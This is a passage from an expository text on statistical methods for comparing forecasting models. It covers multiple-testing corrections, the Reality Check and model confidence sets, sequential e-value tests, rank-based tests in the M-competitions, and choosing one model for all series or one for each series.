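A forecaster with ten candidates could test each against the benchmark at the 5% level. If all ten are exactly as accurate as the benchmark and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false rejection is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In practice, the tests are correlated, because a lucky or unlucky year for the benchmark affects every comparison. If the average losses of all the models, including the benchmark, are equally noisy and their noise is independent, this correlation lowers the chance to about 29%.

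Without a benchmark, every model is compared with every other, and ten models make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. Under the same assumptions, at least one pair will differ significantly 63% of the time even though all ten are equally accurate. Testing only the best model against the worst doesn't avoid the problem, because the forecaster has to look at all ten to find them.

### Correcting the p-values

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false rejection. The Bonferroni correction keeps it at or below 5% by dividing the 5% cut-off by the number of tests, so with ten tests a p-value has to be 0.005 or lower. The correction works however the tests are correlated, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances.

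Holm's method gives the same guarantee and never rejects fewer hypotheses. The forecaster sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, then 0.05/8, and so on, rejecting each null hypothesis until a p-value is above its cut-off. If $m_0$ of the null hypotheses are true, the smallest of their p-values has a cut-off of at most $0.05/m_0$. The chance that any of these $m_0$ p-values falls below $0.05/m_0$ is at most 5%.

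The false discovery rate is the expected share of false rejections among all rejections, with the share counted as zero if there are none. To keep it at or below 5%, the Benjamini–Hochberg method finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest of the ten p-values is at most $0.05k/10$, and rejects the $k$ hypotheses with the smallest p-values. This limit is guaranteed for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation.

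Suppose the ten p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.012, 0.020, 0.041, 0.15, 0.32, 0.55 and 0.81.

| Method | What it limits to 5% | Rejections |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | The chance of a false rejection in each single test | 6 |
| Bonferroni | The chance of any false rejection | 2 |
| Holm | The chance of any false rejection | 3 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | The expected share of false rejections among all rejections | 5 |

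Controlling the false discovery rate suits a first screening, where the forecaster will retest the selected models on new data and can tolerate a few false positives. Controlling the family-wise error rate is safer for a published claim that particular models beat the benchmark.

Bonferroni and Holm can be much too strict when the candidates resemble each other. Ten versions of a regression with slightly different settings give nearly the same forecasts, so ten tests are little more than one test, but Bonferroni still divides the significance threshold by ten. A bootstrap can account for the correlation between the tests by estimating it from the data.

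### The Reality Check

White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, asks whether the best of many candidates really beats a benchmark, given how many the forecaster tried. Let $d_{k,t}$ be the benchmark's loss minus candidate $k$'s loss, so that a positive value favours the candidate. The null hypothesis is that no candidate has a lower expected loss than the benchmark, and the test statistic is the largest of the average advantages:

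$$H_0:\ \max_k E(d_{k,t})\le 0,\qquad V=\max_k \sqrt n\,\bar d_k .$$

In large samples the averages are jointly normal, but there is no usable formula for the largest of many correlated normal variables. White's method therefore estimates its distribution from resampled records:

1. Pick a random date from the record as the first date of a new, artificial record.
2. With probability $q$, pick the next date at random. Otherwise take the date that follows the last one, going back to the start after the end of the record. Repeat until the new record has $n$ dates.
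3. Compute every candidate's average $\bar d_k^*$ over these dates, and then $V^*=\max_k\sqrt n\,(\bar d_k^*-\bar d_k)$.
4. Repeat 500 or 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of the $V^*$ that are at least as large as $V$.

The new record consists of blocks with average length $1/q$, which preserve most of the autocorrelation. Using the same dates for every candidate preserves the correlation between candidates. Subtracting $\bar d_k$ imposes the null hypothesis, because each candidate's resampled advantage then varies around zero.

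White tried the Reality Check on daily returns of the S&P 500 share index. The candidates were all 3,654 regressions that use three out of 29 indicators popular with traders, such as recent price trends, and the benchmark was a constant forecast. Over 758 days from 1991 to 1994, the best candidate predicted the direction of the market correctly 54.7% of the time, against 50.8% for the benchmark. A test that treated this candidate as the only one gave a p-value of 0.0036, while the Reality Check gave 0.20.

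The correction depends on both the number of candidates and how different they are. As White added regressions one by one, the p-value dropped whenever a new one performed best and otherwise rose slowly, sometimes staying flat for a while because the forecasts were so similar. But every model tried still counts toward the correction, including those discarded early.

### Why poor candidates weaken it

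The null hypothesis allows candidates to be worse than the benchmark, but the Reality Check computes its p-value as if every candidate were exactly as good as the benchmark. A very poor candidate can therefore raise the p-value of a good one.

Suppose there is one candidate, and its $\sqrt n\,\bar d$ is 2 with a standard deviation of 1, so the p-value is 0.023. Adding a second candidate that is far worse than the benchmark, and has independent noise with a standard deviation of 3, raises the p-value to 0.27. $V$ is still 2, but step 3 moves the bad candidate's average up to zero, and its noise then often produces the highest value in the resampled records.

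Peter Hansen's 2005 test for superior predictive ability divides each candidate's average advantage by its standard error, so a noisy candidate no longer dominates. In the example, this lowers the p-value to 0.045. The test also stops treating clearly bad candidates as equal to the benchmark. If a candidate is more than $\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}$ standard errors worse than the benchmark (about 1.75 with 100 forecasts), its resampled averages vary around its actual poor average. It then almost never has the highest value, and the p-value returns to 0.023.

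Both tests need a benchmark chosen without looking at the results. A rejection means at least one candidate beats the benchmark, but doesn't identify the best candidate. If the test does not reject, the benchmark may be the best model or tied for best, or the data may be too noisy to tell.

### The model confidence set

Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, drop the benchmark and treat all the models alike. Their procedure removes models from the candidate pool until it can no longer show that those left differ:

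1. Start with the whole candidate pool.
2. Test the hypothesis that all the remaining models have the same expected loss.
3. If the test rejects, remove the worst model and go back to step 2.
4. If it does not reject, stop. The remaining models are the model confidence set.

One version compares each model's average loss $\bar L_i$ with the average $\bar L$ over all models still in the set, and uses the largest standardised gap as the test statistic:

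$$t_i=\frac{\bar L_i-\bar L}{\widehat{\text{se}}(\bar L_i-\bar L)},\qquad T=\max_i t_i .$$

If the test rejects its null hypothesis, the model with the largest $t_i$ is removed. Another version of the test uses the largest $t$-statistic from all pairwise comparisons of the models. Both versions use a block bootstrap to compute the p-value.

The test and the removal rule have to match. A joint test can reject the hypothesis that all the differences are zero because several of them are slightly off zero. That is evidence that the models differ, but it isn't enough to remove any particular one.

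Suppose a wholesaler has 100 forecasts from each of five models. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the noise is normal and independent between models, and each model's average loss has a known standard error of 0.5. The gap between one model and the average of $m$ models has a standard error of $0.5\sqrt{1-1/m}$, and the p-values can be computed without a bootstrap. The wholesaler tests at the 10% level, which gives a 90% set.

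| Round | Models left | Worst model | Its average loss | Average over models left | $T$ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Seasonal naive | 10.6 | 9.10 | 3.35 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 4 | Neural network | 9.8 | 8.73 | 2.48 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 3 | Regression | 8.8 | 8.37 | 1.06 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 2 | ARIMA | 8.3 | 8.15 | 0.42 | 0.67 |

The first two tests reject, so the procedure eliminates the seasonal naive model and the neural network. The third does not, so the procedure stops and keeps the regression, ARIMA and exponential smoothing, whose average loss is 8.0. The fourth round is needed only to give every model its own p-value.

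A model's p-value in this procedure is the largest test p-value from the first round through the round that would remove it. The model belongs to the 90% set if its p-value is at least 0.10. In the table the test p-values rise from round to round, so each model's p-value is the one from its own round. In an example from Hansen and colleagues, the second test has a p-value of 0.04 and the third 0.02. The third model still gets 0.04, because the procedure can remove it only after the second test rejects, which requires a significance level above 0.04.

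Running one test after another doesn't bring back the multiple-testing problem, because the procedure stops at the first test that fails to reject. With enough data, it removes all the inferior models before it removes any of the best ones. Once only the best models are left, the hypothesis of equal accuracy is true, so the test rejects it at most 10% of the time.

### What the set means

In large samples, the 90% set will, at least 90% of the time, contain every model with the lowest expected loss. This describes the procedure, like the coverage of a confidence interval. A p-value of 0.43 for the regression does not mean a 43% chance that it is the best model. The set also depends on the loss the forecaster chose, and all its members may be worse than a model left out of the pool.

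The models in the set are also not equally accurate. If the wholesaler had the same average losses from only 25 forecasts, the standard errors would double, the first test would have a p-value of 0.23, and all five models would stay. With 400 forecasts, the regression would also be removed, with a p-value of 0.051. The amount of data therefore determines whether the set includes the seasonal naive model, whose average loss is a third higher than smoothing's.

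The same thing happened when Hansen and colleagues compared 19 forecasts of US consumer price inflation. For 1970–1983, when inflation swung widely, the 75% set had seven members. For 1984–1996, when inflation was calm, it had 18, with root mean squared errors from 1.21 to 1.70. The highest error was about 40% above the lowest, but the data from those years contained too little information to tell the two forecasts apart.

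In the calm years, the only forecast that dropped out was the one that repeated last month's inflation rate. The forecast that repeated the past year's rate had the lowest error. Two earlier studies had disagreed about whether forecasts based on unemployment could beat a "no change" benchmark, and Hansen and colleagues trace the disagreement to the studies' use of these two different benchmarks. The result of a test against a single benchmark would have depended on which one the forecaster picked.

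The set can shrink quickly when the models tend to have large losses in the same months. In one of the paper's simulations, ten models made 250 forecasts, and the worst model's expected loss was only about 0.3 standard deviations above the best one's. The 90% set contained 6.5 models on average when the models' losses were uncorrelated, and 1.5 when the losses had a correlation of 0.95. In both cases, the set included the best model at least about 99% of the time. When nine models were all worse than the tenth by a fifth of a standard deviation, it took about 800 forecasts to remove all nine.

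Adding a poor model can also keep another poor model in the set. If the wholesaler had only two models, with average losses of 8.0 and 9.2, the p-value would be 0.09 and the worse one would drop out of the 90% set. Adding a third model with an average loss of 9.3 raises the p-value of the first test to 0.37, and all three stay. They also stay if the test uses the largest $t$-statistic between two models, which gives a p-value of 0.16. So the forecaster shouldn't add near-copies of weak models to the pool.

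The bootstrap version of the model confidence set requires the same conditions as the tests for two forecasts. The loss differentials must have a stable mean and no extremely heavy tails, and the blocks must be long enough to capture their autocorrelation. Hansen and colleagues refitted their inflation models on a moving window because the differentials were unlikely to be stationary with an expanding one. Nested models with estimated coefficients also need special care. Comparing models across many separate products requires other methods, such as tests based on ranks. Some forecasters use the set to decide which models to average.

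### Looking again every month

A forecaster who tests once a month and stops at the first significant result is also running many tests. Even if two forecasts are equally accurate, their average loss differential drifts up and down by chance, and each test is another opportunity to catch it at an extreme. Henzi and Ziegel (2022), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated 600 forecasts and applied a 5% test after 150, 300, 450 and 600. When stopping early was allowed, the test rejected a true null hypothesis 12% of the time. Testing more often raised this to as much as 15%. A forecaster who tested after every new outcome indefinitely would be certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually.

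If the forecaster plans exactly four looks, Bonferroni's cut-off of 0.0125 at each one is enough. For an open-ended comparison, Henzi and Ziegel propose e-values. An e-value is a number that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It works like the balance of someone who starts with 1 and bets against the null hypothesis. If $d_t$ is again the benchmark's loss minus the candidate's, and always lies between −½ and ½, the balance after $n$ forecasts can be

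$$E_n=\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1+\lambda_t d_t),\qquad 0\le\lambda_t\le 1,$$

where the forecaster chooses the stake $\lambda_t$ before seeing the outcome. If the candidate is never expected to do better than the benchmark, each factor has an expected value of at most 1 given everything known so far, so no choice of stakes can make the balance grow on average. A result called Ville's inequality then says that the chance of the balance ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20. The forecaster can check it after every outcome and reject at the 5% level as soon as it reaches 20.

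This approach has less power than a single test at the end. Suppose the candidate's loss is lower by 0.2 in 60% of cases and higher by 0.2 in the rest, independently each time. With a stake of 1, the balance typically takes about 150 forecasts to reach 20. It reaches 20 within 150 forecasts in about six out of ten records, whereas a single one-sided test after 150 forecasts would reject in about eight out of ten. In Henzi and Ziegel's simulations, more power was lost on forecasts two or three steps ahead, because overlapping forecasts make the bets harder to combine. On real rain forecasts for four European airports, however, their e-values and the ordinary tests mostly led to the same conclusions.

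Henzi and Ziegel's null hypothesis is that one forecast is at least as good as the other at every date, so rejecting it shows only that the other forecast was better on at least one date. Choe and Ramdas (2023), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, instead test whether one forecaster is better on average, and also give confidence sequences. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each outcome. With a probability of at least 95%, every interval contains the true average difference up to its date. An ordinary 95% interval has that probability only at one date chosen in advance. The method doesn't assume that accuracy stays constant, but its main version needs losses with known limits, such as the squared error of a probability.

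Choe and Ramdas applied a confidence sequence to the win probabilities that the website FiveThirtyEight and Las Vegas bookmakers gave for 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. After about 10,000 games, the sequence indicated that the bookmakers had been more accurate on average. Someone following the comparison could have stopped there without invalidating the result.

### A confidence set that updates

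*Sequential model confidence sets* (Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) extends this to a whole pool of models. Each model has a separate balance against each rival, and these balances are averaged. To correct for testing many models, the method replaces each model's average with the lowest mean of the averages in any group that includes that model. A model leaves the 90% set when its corrected value reaches 10. The probability that the set contains all the best models at every date is at least 90%, even in short records.

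"Best" can mean best at every date, best on average up to every date, or best on average so far. Under the last definition, a model can leave the set of best models and later return. Arnold and colleagues found that methods for correcting wind gust forecasts did this at some German weather stations, becoming competitive again years later, after an update to the underlying weather model.

They also applied the method to six models that forecast US Covid-19 deaths one week ahead, from June 2020 to March 2024. They compared the models at four quantiles and used the strictest definition, under which a model must be the best at every date. Two ensembles stayed in the 90% set throughout. One combined all the models submitted to the national forecast hub and the other combined only the ten with the best recent record, but the difference between them was not significant. The epidemiological model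 PSI-draft dropped out earlier than a simple benchmark that repeated the latest count. Health officials could have seen this during the pandemic, but under this definition leaving the set means only that a model was not the best every week.

The guarantee makes the sets larger than they need to be. In a simulation with 49 forecasters and 1,000 dates, the sequential set kept the best one in all 1,000 runs, although its 90% level allowed it to miss in 100. It still had 8.4 members on average at the end. The original model confidence set was generally smaller, but it contained the best forecaster only about 80% of the time. Someone who will look once, at a date fixed in advance, can use the original method if the record is long, while the sequential version is for people who intend to keep checking.

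## Comparing and choosing models across many series

A wholesaler that forecasts sales of 5,000 products usually wants one conclusion from all the forecasts. If it averaged the raw errors, products that sell thousands of units a month would outweigh everything else. Scaled errors such as MASE reduce this problem, but a few series with unusual histories can still dominate the average. Forecasters therefore often compare how the models rank on each series instead of the size of their errors.

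### The Friedman test and the critical difference

On each series, the most accurate model gets rank 1, the next one rank 2, and so on. Tied models share the average of their ranks. Let $R_j$ be model $j$'s average rank over $N$ series, and $k$ the number of models. The Friedman test uses the statistic

$$\chi^2_F=\frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(R_j-\frac{k+1}{2}\right)^2.$$

Under the null hypothesis, every ordering of the models is equally likely, so the average ranks should be close to $(k+1)/2$. The statistic grows as the ranks spread out, and in large samples it follows a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom.

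Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, works through an example with four versions of a decision-tree program on 14 data sets. Their average ranks were 1.96, 2.00, 2.89 and 3.14, and the statistic was 9.28, above the 5% critical value of 7.81. The chi-squared version tends to reject too seldom, so Demšar prefers to convert it to

$$F_F=\frac{(N-1)\chi^2_F}{N(k-1)-\chi^2_F},$$

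which is 3.69 here, against a critical value of 2.85. Both versions reject the hypothesis that the four programs are equally good, but neither identifies which ones differ.

The Nemenyi test compares the average ranks of every pair. On one series, a rank has variance $(k^2-1)/12$ under the null hypothesis. Two models' ranks have covariance $-(k+1)/12$, because one model can move up only if another moves down. The difference between two ranks therefore has variance $k(k+1)/6$, and two models differ significantly if their average ranks are at least this far apart:

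$$CD=q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}.$$

This is the critical difference. The multiplier $q$ comes from the distribution of the gap between the largest and smallest of $k$ normal variables. It limits the chance of any false rejection to 5% when all the models are equally accurate.

For Demšar's four programs, $q$ is 2.569 and the critical difference is 1.25. The best and worst average ranks are only 1.18 apart, so the Nemenyi test finds no significant difference between any pair, even though the Friedman test rejected the hypothesis that all four perform equally. Comparing only the original program with the three tuned versions requires three comparisons instead of six. That lowers the critical difference to 1.16, and one of the tuned versions is significantly better than the original.

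With ten models, $q$ is 3.164, so the critical difference for 50 series is $3.164\times\sqrt{110/300}=1.92$ ranks. It falls to 0.61 with 500 series and 0.19 with 5,000.

Hewamalage and colleagues consider multiple comparisons with the best practically equivalent to the Nemenyi test, but it presents the information in a chart. The chart plots each model's average rank with an interval of half a critical difference on either side, and a model is significantly worse than the best one if their intervals don't overlap. *Forecast Linear Augmented Projection (FLAP)* (2024) uses such a chart, with ranks based on each series' mean squared error.

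### Ranks in the M-competitions

The M-competitions are large public contests in which many forecasting methods predict the same series. The organisers of the third contest drew their conclusions without formal tests. Koning, Franses and colleagues (2005) reanalysed that contest in *The M3 Competition*, which introduced multiple comparisons to the evaluation of economic forecasts. They confirmed that some methods were significantly better than others and that more complex methods were not generally more accurate.

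The fifth contest, M5, asked for forecasts of Walmart's daily unit sales over 28 days. It had 30,490 series for single products in single stores, and 42,840 including totals for products, departments, stores, states and the whole market. The official score gave each of the twelve levels of aggregation equal weight, and weighted the series within each level by dollar sales. The organisers' report, *M5 accuracy competition* (2021), also compared the top 50 teams and the best benchmark, a form of exponential smoothing, by average rank over all the series.

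The two orders were very different. The teams that officially placed 8th, 10th and 11th had the three best average ranks. The winner came 13th of 51 by average rank, and the runner-up came 48th, behind the benchmark. For 51 methods on 42,840 series, the formula gives a critical difference of about 0.4 ranks, so even small gaps were significant. The orders differ because 71% of the series are single products in single stores. These series get 71% of the weight in an average rank but one twelfth in the official score. A retailer that cares most about its expensive, fast-selling products should prefer the official score.

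Ranks also hide large failures. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that a model that is slightly better than its rivals on 99 series and disastrous on the hundredth gets an excellent average rank. *MARS* (2026) proposes rank statistics that account for the size of the differences. It also criticises the Nemenyi test for missing real differences when there are few data sets.

Having many series does not guarantee a stable ranking either. Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021), in *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, repeatedly split the product–store series into two halves of 15,245 and ranked the same submissions on each half. Under the official score, the top five teams' rankings on the two halves had an average correlation of only 0.29. When every series counted equally, the correlation was almost perfect. A few large totals heavily influence the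 official score, so it contains less information about the teams than the number of series suggests.

### Other models can change the result

A model's average rank depends on every model in the pool. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) shows that adding or removing other models can change whether a test on average ranks finds a significant difference between two models.

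In one example, model A beats model B on ten data sets and loses to it on the other ten, always by the same margin. Tests that compare only these two models give a p-value of 1. The example then adds three more models. Where B wins, all three rank between B and A, so B is four places ahead. Where A wins, none of them ranks between the two, so A is only one place ahead. The average ranks now differ by 1.5, which exceeds the critical difference of 1.4, so B counts as significantly better than A even though neither model's results have changed.

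A researcher can cause this by including several weaker versions of a new model. When the new model beats an older rival, its weaker versions may beat the rival too and push it several places down, but when the rival wins, it finishes only one place ahead of the new model.

Including other models in a rank test can also hide a real difference between two models. Benavoli and colleagues simulated results on 20 data sets in which B was clearly better than A and three other models were far better than both. A test of A against B alone detected the difference 94% of the time, while the rank test on all five models detected it 4.6% of the time. A and B could finish only fourth or fifth, but the critical difference is calculated as if each could finish anywhere from first to fifth, which makes it $\sqrt5$ times as large as it would be for two places.

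Benavoli and colleagues recommend testing each pair of models separately, with a correction for the number of pairs. The sign test counts the series on which each model has the lower error. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is usually more powerful, ranks the differences in error by size, then compares the rank totals for the differences favouring each model. It assumes that the differences are symmetrically distributed and comparable in size across series, so forecasters should use scaled errors.

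This advice is sound for comparing particular pairs of models. Anyone who still wants a chart of average ranks should at least decide which models to include before seeing the results.

### Totals and individual customers

Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, tested how much the level of aggregation matters. They used 67 months of data from their employer, an online marketplace where businesses hire technicians for on-site work. The data are the monthly value of completed work for each customer. The firm's production model takes the value from the same month of the previous year and adjusts it for recent momentum.

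The study compared this model with up to 24 others. Six were pretrained, which means they learn from large collections of other series and then forecast new ones without further fitting. In the comparison by customer, each model forecast the next six months from each of eight dates, for 1,887 customers with enough history.

| | Market total | Individual customers |
|---|---|---|
| Series | 1 | 1,887 |
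| Forecast origins | 22 | 8 |
| Models compared | 19 | 25 |
| Place of the production model | 2nd | 23rd |
| Models significantly better than it | 0 | 19 |
| Models significantly worse than it | 10 | 4 |
| Errors pooled in each Diebold-Mariano test | 126 | 66,068 |

The columns differ in more than the level of aggregation, so Islam and Mohammed repeated the comparison with the same 19 models and eight origins. The production model was again second on the total but ranked 17th for individual customers. The weight of small customers explains little of this, since the production model still ranked 20th of 25 when customers were weighted by average monthly volume.

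This is probably because customers' ups and downs mostly cancel in the total. In a typical month, the total moves by 7% of its average level, while the median customer's series moves by 32%. Almost any seasonal model can forecast the smooth total well. For a single customer, last year's value for the same month contains a lot of noise, and the production model copies that noise into its forecast.

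Islam and Mohammed divided all the customers into groups by size and forecast each group's total. The production model's standing fell gradually as the number of groups grew. By average rank, it placed fifth of 19 with one group, 12th with five, 14th with 25, 16th with 125 and 17th with 625.

They then ran the same procedure on monthly totals from the M5 data and on Australian tourism data. These tests compared six simple models with a baseline of the same kind as the production model. A second M5 comparison added five pretrained models.

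| Data | Baseline's place on the total | Baseline's place on individual series | Rivals significantly better on individual series |
|---|---|---|---|
| M5, simple models | 1st of 7 | 7th of 7 | 6 of 6 |
| M5, with pretrained models | 2nd of 12 | 12th of 12 | 11 of 11 |
| Tourism | 1st of 7 | 7th of 7 | 1 of 6 |

The tourism data provide a check on the explanation because their 304 series are already smooth and seasonal, so adding them up cancels less noise. The baseline still fell to last place, but only one rival was significantly better. The smaller number of series doesn't explain why there was only one, because three to six rivals remained significantly better in random samples of 304 M5 series.

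The M5 contest itself had the opposite pattern. The top 50 teams beat the benchmark by an average of 40% on the market total but only 3% at the product levels. The contest included strong models that learned from many series at once, so a simple model isn't always safest on the total. The effect of aggregation level on the ranking also depends on which models are compared.

The ranking also depended on the kind of customer and on whether the models were judged on point forecasts or prediction intervals. Islam and Mohammed divided customers into four classes by how often and how evenly they buy, and three different models ranked first across those classes. The correlation between the 25 models' rankings on point forecasts and on prediction intervals was 0.39 overall and 0.02 for customers who buy only occasionally. It was 0.89 on the M5 data, so the weak correlation may be specific to the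 marketplace.

### Pooling errors from related series

In Diebold-Mariano tests, no model was significantly better than the production model on 126 errors for the total, but 19 were on 66,068 pooled customer errors. Islam and Mohammed argue that the number of errors decides the result. More errors do give the test more power, but the two tests also compare different forecasts, and the differences between individual customers' forecasts are not small. TimesFM 2.5, one of the pretrained models, had a lower error than the production model in 75% of the comparisons. That advantage is too large to be a trivial difference made significant by a huge sample.

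A more serious problem with pooling is that errors for different customers in the same month are related. A recession or a holiday affects many of them at once. The small-sample correction deals with correlation over time within one series of differentials, not with correlation between customers. If any two customers' loss differentials in the same month have correlation $\rho$, the average over $N$ customers contains as much information as

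$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 1,887 customers and a correlation of only 0.01, that is 95. However many customers the firm adds, it can't exceed 100.

The forecaster can fix this by averaging the loss differentials over all the series in each month and testing the resulting series of monthly averages. Effects shared across customers then appear as variation between months, which the test can account for. Islam and Mohammed did this with 25 monthly averages, and all 19 models remained significantly better than the production model. Their conclusion about individual customers therefore doesn't depend on treating 66,068 errors as independent.

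A pooled test can also favour the model with the worse average score. LightGBM, a machine-learning model, had a lower average RMSSE than the production model but was significantly worse in the pooled test, which used absolute errors. A report should use the same loss for the ranking and the test, or explain why they differ.

The Friedman and Nemenyi tests also require independent series. The M5 series are not independent, because the store and state totals are sums of the product series. In the marketplace study, each customer appears at up to eight origins. When Islam and Mohammed kept only one random origin per customer, the critical difference rose from 0.37 to 0.92 ranks, while the order of the models hardly changed. Keeping one origin removes the repetition within customers, but customers can still be related to each other.

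### Do ranks escape the effect of sample size?

Islam and Mohammed recommend also reporting the critical difference, because almost any gap is significant in a large enough sample. They say the critical difference "does not inflate with the number of series", but it shrinks as that number grows, because the number of series is in the formula's denominator, and so smaller gaps become significant. In their own results, the critical difference increases from 0.37 to 0.92, which is almost exactly what the formula gives for a sixth as many observations ($0.37\times\sqrt6=0.91$).

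A significant rank difference can mean little when there are many series. With only two models, the Nemenyi test amounts to a sign test. A model then needs to be more accurate on about 64% of 50 series to be significantly better, but on only 51.4% of 5,000 series.

Hewamalage and colleagues don't regard this as a fault, since more data provide better evidence that a small difference exists. But the gap between average ranks is a better guide to whether the difference matters, because it settles towards a fixed value as the number of series grows. In the marketplace study, the production model's average rank was 16.8 and the best model's was 10.3, which is a large gap. The five best models were within 0.37 ranks of each other, and the seven best were within 0.92. With a hundred times as much data, the test could separate most of these models, but choosing between them would matter no more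 than it does now.

Ranks do not measure the size of the improvement, so a report should also give the average reduction in error and the share of series on which each model wins.

### Uncertainty in a benchmark with pretrained models

Islam and Mohammed's benchmark reports uncertainty using p-values against the production model, corrected for the false discovery rate, along with average ranks and a critical difference. It also includes a bootstrap that redraws customers with replacement and ranks the models again. The production model came 23rd in 1,992 of 2,000 redraws and never moved by more than one place. One of two neural networks trained on all the customers together always came first.

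That bootstrap measures how much the ranking depends on which customers are in the data. It keeps the same calendar months, so it can't show how the ranking might change in another period. Randomness in training is a separate source of uncertainty. When Islam and Mohammed ran the benchmark twice, this randomness changed one neural network's score only in the third decimal place.

None of these measures would show whether a pretrained model had already seen the test data. The M5 data are public, and Islam and Mohammed could not rule out that some of the pretrained models had been trained on them. Such training could make a model look more accurate than it would be on new data, without widening the confidence interval. Their marketplace data are private, which makes that part of the comparison more trustworthy.

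### One model for all series or one for each

Once the wholesaler has compared its models, it can use the best overall model for all products (aggregate selection) or choose a model for each product separately (individual selection). Different products may need different models, but each product's record is short and noisy.

A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose model A's true advantage over model B varies across products, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$. Validation measures each product's advantage with noise of standard deviation $s$, and everything is normally distributed. Using A for every product gives an average improvement over B of $\mu$. Using A only where it had the lower validation error gives

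$$\mu\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{v}\right)+\frac{\tau^2}{v}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{v}\right),\qquad v=\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2},$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. With $\mu=1$ and $\tau=2$, aggregate selection improves on B by 1 unit. Individual selection would improve on it by 1.40 without noise, by 1.17 if $s=2$ and by only 0.94 if $s=4$. So even though B really is better for 31% of the products, the wholesaler should use A for all of them if the records are noisy enough.

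Early evidence was mixed in the same way. Fildes (1989), in *Evaluation of Aggregate and Individual Forecast Method Selection Rules*, compared aggregate and individual selection on 263 series from one organisation. The two were about equally accurate at short horizons, and individual selection did better at longer ones. But aggregate selection was simpler, and it was comparably accurate when the choice was based on many series and many dates.

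Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Simple versus complex selection rules for forecasting many time series*, tested every possible pool of two to twelve models, drawn from a set of twelve, on 998 monthly series from the third M-competition. The table gives typical median percentage errors across these pools when individual selection used the average error over all 18 horizons. The last column shows the error from knowing in advance which of the twelve models would do best on each series.

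| Series | Number | One model for all | One per series | Perfect hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 998 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| Seasonal | 608 | 9.2 | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| Not seasonal | 390 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| Hard to predict | 304 | 9.6 | 8.7 | 6.3 |
| One model usually near the top | 428 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| Stable ranking of models over time | 249 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Individual selection closed only about a tenth of the gap between aggregate selection, which uses one model for all series, and choosing with perfect hindsight. It helped most on hard-to-predict series, where repeating the last value had beaten the typical model. On non-seasonal series it was worse than aggregate selection. Fildes and Petropoulos expected it to do best where the ranking of models was stable, but its typical error there was almost the same as aggregate selection's.

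Individual selection beat aggregate selection in 96% of the 2,712 pools that had five to eight models with loosely correlated errors. These pools all come from the same twelve models and 998 series, so the evidence is weaker than this figure makes it look. At a company with 251 short series of household and personal care products, individual selection again had a lower typical error than aggregate selection (29.3% versus 31.4%), but a plain average of the models did best.

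Nobody could choose models as well in advance as with hindsight, because the model with the lowest error on a series is often ahead partly by luck. In the M5 contest, 415 teams beat the best benchmark with the submission they chose, and 672 would have beaten it with their best submission. The organisers suspect that misleading validation scores caused many of the wrong choices.

Islam and Mohammed tested a rule that the firm already uses. For each customer, the rule ranks the models by average error at earlier origins, discards those with large biases or too few scores, and averages the forecasts of the best three. When they replayed it with only the data available at each date, it lowered the average RMSSE from 0.946 for the production model to 0.724. Choosing the single best model for each customer and date in hindsight would have given 0.540, so the rule closed 55% of the gap.

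However, a single good model for everyone closed almost as much of the gap. DeepAR, one of the two neural networks at the top of the ranking, closed 52%, with the production model used where the history was too short. The best model that could forecast every customer closed 54%. Most of the improvement therefore came from replacing the poor production model, and choosing separately for each customer added about 0.01 or less to the reduction in RMSSE. When the baseline was a good single model instead of the production model, the rule closed only about 1% to 5% of the remaining gap, which is no better than Fildes and Petropoulos found.

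Even that comparison mixes the effects of selection and averaging, because the firm's rule averages three models. The averaging may explain the rule's small lead. But Islam and Mohammed picked the single models after seeing the benchmark results, which gives those models a slight advantage. On the M5 data the rule closed 65% of the gap, but the baseline there was the least accurate model in the pool, so again much of the gap was easy to close.

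The result also depended on scaling every model's errors the same way. In their first analysis, Islam and Mohammed found the rule much worse than the production model. They had divided the rule's errors by the seasonal naive model's mean absolute error, but the other models' errors by its root mean squared error. Because the mean absolute error is smaller, dividing by it inflated the rule's scaled error and reversed the conclusion.

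Choosing one model for each group of similar series bases each choice on more data than individual selection does, while still allowing for differences between products. Vangumalli, Nikolopoulos and Litsiou (2021) tested this approach on 645 yearly series from the third M-competition in *Aggregate selection, individual selection, and cluster selection* and concluded that it can beat aggregate selection. The wholesaler could start with groups it already understands, such as seasonal products and products that sell only occasionally, and keep them separate only if different models continue to forecast them best on later data.

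## Whether a significance test should decide which model is used

Most forecasters who compare models already use one, the incumbent. When a challenger has a lower validation error, some switch to it on that basis alone, while others switch only if the difference is statistically significant, usually at the 5% level.

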